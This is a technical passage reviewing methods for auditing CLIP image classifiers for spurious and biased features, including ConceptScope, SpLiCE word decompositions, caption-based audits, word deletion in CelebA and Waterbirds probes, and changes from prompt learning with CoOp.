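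Choi and Lim looked for signs that 34 ImageNet classifiers rely on features that tend to accompany a class but don't define it. They divided test images into four groups by whether the defining features were strong or weak and whether the accompanying features were strong or weak, then measured accuracy on each group. Accuracy was highest when both kinds of feature were strong and lowest when both were weak. It was second highest when only the defining features were strong, which suggests that the defining features matter more. But images without the usual background may also be harder for other reasons, such as an odd camera angle, so the drop in accuracy may not be entirely due to the background.

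### How ConceptScope decides what counts as bias

In a SpLiCE audit, a person decides which words are suspicious. Choi and Lim criticize this and offer ConceptScope as an automatic alternative. ConceptScope uses a sparse autoencoder to learn 32,768 directions from CLIP's embeddings of image patches. It discards directions that respond clearly to no images or to nearly all, which leaves 3,103. GPT-4o names each direction from the five images that activate it most strongly.

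For each class, ConceptScope then separates "target" concepts, which are needed to recognize the class, from "context" concepts, which are not. Let $s(x)$ be the cosine similarity between image x and the class name. The method covers up the region where a concept is active, giving the image $x_{-c}$, and separately keeps only that region, giving $x_c$. The alignment score is

$$A = \frac{1}{2}\left[\operatorname{mean}\frac{s(x)}{s(x_{-c})} + \operatorname{mean}\frac{s(x_c)}{s(x)}\right],$$

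where the means are over images of the class. In one picture of a freight car, covering the region for "freight train" lowered the similarity from 0.25 to 0.20, and keeping only that region raised it to 0.27. The score for this picture is therefore (1.25 + 1.08)/2, or 1.17. Covering the railway tracks made almost no difference, and keeping only the tracks lowered the similarity, so the tracks are context.

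A context concept counts as a "bias" concept if its average strength in the class is at least one standard deviation above the mean for the class's context concepts. By this rule, classes across several datasets had an average of 2.45 bias concepts each. Examples include necklaces for mannequins and New York City for ice rinks.

The rule compares concepts only within a class, although Choi and Lim define bias concepts as strongly correlated with specific classes. Grass could therefore count as a bias for cows, sheep and horses, even though it would not help a classifier tell them apart. Choi and Lim don't say how many of the bias concepts in these datasets a manual check would confirm.

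The automatic decision also depends on CLIP. If CLIP could recognize a sea turtle only on a beach, the beach would count as a target concept, and the audit would not report it as a bias. In the albatross test, ocean correctly counted as context, with scores of 0.83 and 0.88 on the two backgrounds, compared with 1.05 and 1.15 for seabird. Three CLIP models trained on different data also agreed closely on how to sort the concepts (a Cohen's kappa of 0.875, where 1 is perfect agreement), but comparing them would not reveal a bias that all three share.

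Choi and Lim are right that a SpLiCE audit requires human judgment, but this is less of a weakness than they suggest. Auditors should not use a similarity score to decide whether swimwear is part of what "woman" means. Automatic sorting is more useful for narrowing down the concepts in a thousand classes before a person reviews them.

### Captions and keywords

One can also audit a dataset by having a model write a caption for every image and then counting words or asking a language model what each caption implies. Choi and Lim compared ConceptScope with captions from two models, BLIP-2 and LLaVA-NeXT. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, for detecting labelled attributes:

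| Attributes | BLIP-2 captions | LLaVA-NeXT captions | ConceptScope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Textures | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Backgrounds | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| Facial attributes | 0.27 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| Emotions | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Actions | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Average | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

Captions often use generic terms, such as "pattern" for a dotted pattern, or leave out the background. However, ConceptScope had an advantage in this test because Choi and Lim used labelled training images to choose the best direction and threshold for each attribute, but did no such tuning for the captions. Those labels would not be available in a real audit for unknown biases.

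This comparison did not include SpLiCE. SpLiCE's fixed vocabulary makes its words easier to count across images than the words in free-form captions, and its lists can include features that captions omit, such as "blackandwhite bw". However, captions can describe relationships between things, such as a person holding a dog.

Other methods group the images that a classifier gets wrong and describe each group with CLIP or generated captions. One version looks for keywords that are more common in the captions of misclassified images than in those of correctly classified ones. Unlike a SpLiCE audit of the data, these methods provide evidence that the classifier has a problem. But Choi and Lim point out that these methods find nothing if the test set contains no counterexamples, such as seabirds away from the ocean. They also don't show how common the spurious feature is in the training data.

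Choi and Lim tested how well ConceptScope finds known biases, comparing it with three methods based on classifier errors. Each method had to retrieve ten images with the relevant feature. ConceptScope and two of the others, FACTS and ViG-Bias, were right every time on Waterbirds and CelebA. On NICO++, a harder dataset with many backgrounds, ConceptScope was right 73% to 74% of the time, compared with 60% to 67% for ViG-Bias, the next best method. The test shows that ConceptScope can find images with a known bias, but it doesn't measure how many false alarms ConceptScope raises.

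### Deleting words

Once an audit has found an unwanted feature, one can set the weights of its words to zero. For zero-shot classification, this means rebuilding the embedding from the remaining words. For a linear probe trained on the word weights, with the score

$$b + \beta_1w_1 + \beta_2w_2 + \dots + \beta_mw_m,$$

setting $w_i$ to zero has the same effect as setting the coefficient $\beta_i$ to zero. The second option edits the classifier once and leaves the images' weights alone.

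Bhalla and colleagues tried this on CelebA portraits by deleting the words "eyewear" and "glasses". They wanted the classifier to get worse at detecting glasses but not at identifying gender.

| Classifier | Glasses, before | Glasses, after | Gender, before | Gender, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, SpLiCE | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Linear probe | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.85 |

They describe the deletion as "surgical". This fits the zero-shot result for gender, where accuracy fell by one point. But the probe's error rate for gender rose from 11% to 15%, an increase of more than a third. One possible reason is that men and women in the dataset wear glasses at different rates, so the probe had been using glasses as evidence of gender.

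The results of these tests are hard to interpret because the paper does not give the proportion of people with glasses. Only about 6.5% of the portraits in CelebA as a whole show glasses, so a program that always answers "no glasses" is right about 93.5% of the time. If the tests had this balance, both classifiers were less accurate than that program even before the deletion. An accuracy of 0.69 would then be consistent with complete removal, because answering "glasses" at random for 28% of the pictures would give the same accuracy.

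A trained probe rarely does worse than always giving the most common answer, so Bhalla and colleagues probably used a more balanced set. If half of the people wore glasses, guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5. The probe's 0.59 would be fairly close to that, but the zero-shot accuracy of 0.69 would retain half of its original advantage over guessing.

Accuracy could fall to 0.5 even if the information were still there. Suppose people with glasses have a score of 2, everyone else has −2, and the classifier answers "glasses" for scores above zero. If deleting the words lowers the score for people with glasses to −0.5, the classifier answers "no glasses" for everyone and is right half the time in a balanced test. But a threshold of −1 would still separate the two groups perfectly. A better test would train a new probe on the edited weights and measure how well it detects glasses.

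Deleting "eyewear" from an image's word list can leave some of the same information in related words such as "sunglasses" or "spectacles". Suppose "eyewear" has a weight of 0.15 and a cosine of 0.6 with the class sentence for glasses, while "sunglasses" has a weight of 0.10 and a cosine of 0.5. They contribute 0.09 and 0.05 to the class score, so deleting "eyewear" leaves more than a third of their combined contribution. The solver may also choose "eyewear" for one portrait and "spectacles" for a similar one, in which case deleting "eyewear" affects only the first.

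Removing the word from the vocabulary and solving again can make this worse. In the earlier example, the near-synonyms "horse" and "mare" each had a weight of 0.13. Setting "horse" to zero after solving leaves "mare" at 0.13, but solving again without "horse" raises "mare" to 0.25, which replaces nearly all of the lost weight. One should therefore set the weights of the whole group of related words to zero after solving.

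Words for other things can also indicate glasses. For example, "grandfather" is evidence of glasses if older people in the dataset wear them more often. *Probing the Probes* (2025) shows that linear probes for a concept often reach high accuracy while relying heavily on features that are only correlated with it. A glasses probe that relied on such features would keep some of its accuracy even if every word for glasses were deleted, and deleting the correlated words too would damage other predictions.

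Bhalla and colleagues trained a probe to distinguish landbirds from waterbirds in the Waterbirds dataset. The probe relied on backgrounds, so they deleted words for land backgrounds, such as "bamboo" and "forest". Accuracy rose from 0.48 to 0.60 for waterbirds on land and fell from 0.98 to 0.97 for landbirds on land. The edit is useful, but the probe still misclassified 40% of the waterbirds on land.

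Words for water may explain part of the remaining errors, because Bhalla and colleagues deleted only words for land. Suppose the probe's score for "waterbird" starts at −1, rises by 0.8 if the bird looks like a waterbird, rises by 1 for "ocean" and falls by 1 for "forest". A positive score means "waterbird". A waterbird then scores 0.8 on water and −1.2 on land. Deleting "forest" raises the land score only to −0.2, so the prediction is still wrong, because the image lacks the 1 point that "ocean" would add.

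Bhalla and colleagues report results for only the two groups on land. They describe the result as an improvement in the worst group, but deleting land words could also have affected landbirds on water. Waterbirds on land make up about a ninth of the standard test set, so overall accuracy would rise by only about one percentage point if the two groups on water stayed the same. The training set also contains more landbirds than waterbirds, which encourages a probe to answer "landbird" when the evidence is weak.

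Zhao and colleagues removed backgrounds by deleting some of their 50 learned directions, and reported a 22.6% increase in accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group. They used zero-shot classification, so this gain is not directly comparable to one measured with a trained probe. Their directions are perpendicular, which helps here because deleting one removes everything along it. The vectors for "forest" and "jungle" overlap, so deleting one word can leave part of its vector in the other.

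*S$^2$COPE* instead corrected the training data, using its phrases to filter the skin-lesion images and then retraining the classifier. Adding a patch then caused errors in 59.9% of the malignant images, down from 74.9%. The classifier still relied heavily on patches, perhaps partly because the filter had missed about one in six of the images that contained them.

### Auditing learned prompts

The same decomposition can describe how training changes the text embeddings in a CLIP classifier. Prompt learning replaces a template such as "A photo of a {class}" with vectors trained to improve accuracy. *What Does Prompt Learning Change?* decomposed each class's text embedding before and after training with CoOp, a widely used prompt learning method, on 11 datasets with 16 training images per class.

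On average, 1.6 of the ten highest-weighted words were still in the top ten after training, and 6.8 had fallen below rank 100. The lists changed most for EuroSAT's satellite images, where 0.3 of the ten words remained, and least for OxfordPets, where 3.1 remained. For the class "Annual Crop Land", "farmland" and "crops" dropped out of the top ten, while "defend" and "baseman" entered it. For a Fiat convertible, "fiat" and "convertible" stayed near the top, but "typewriter" rose.

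If "baseman" appeared in an image audit, it would be a reason to check the pictures for baseball players. Satellite images of fields are unlikely to contain any, so it is more plausible that the trained embedding has moved in a direction that no word in the vocabulary describes well. The vocabulary comes from general web captions and probably contains few terms for satellite images.

The paper also derives a reason why unfamiliar words might rise. Let z be the text embedding of the correct class, f an image embedding and $s = f \cdot z$ their similarity. Increasing the weight of word j changes the similarity in proportion to

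$$f \cdot c_j - s\,(z \cdot c_j).$$

The second term is large for words that are already close to the prompt. Suppose s is 0.25 and "crops" has a cosine of 0.3 with the image and 0.8 with the prompt. Its value is 0.3 − 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.1. An unrelated word with a cosine of 0.2 with the image and 0 with the prompt has a value of 0.2, so adding it would improve the match more. This is only an intuition about CoOp, because CoOp adjusts the prompt's vectors and not the word weights.

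Datasets whose word weights changed more also tended to gain more accuracy (r = 0.64, p = 0.035). With only 11 datasets, the 95% confidence interval for this correlation runs from about 0.06 to 0.90. EuroSAT may account for much of the correlation, since it has both the largest change in its top words and the largest accuracy gain, 60.3 percentage points.

The paper acknowledges that part of the change in the lists may come from the solver, because similar words can replace one another. Each prompt has about 450 overlapping words, so a small change in its embedding could reorder the top ten. Training the same prompts twice from different random seeds would show how much of the change is meaningful. If two runs with similar accuracy also shared only one or two top words, the new words would be weak evidence of what the classifier had learned.
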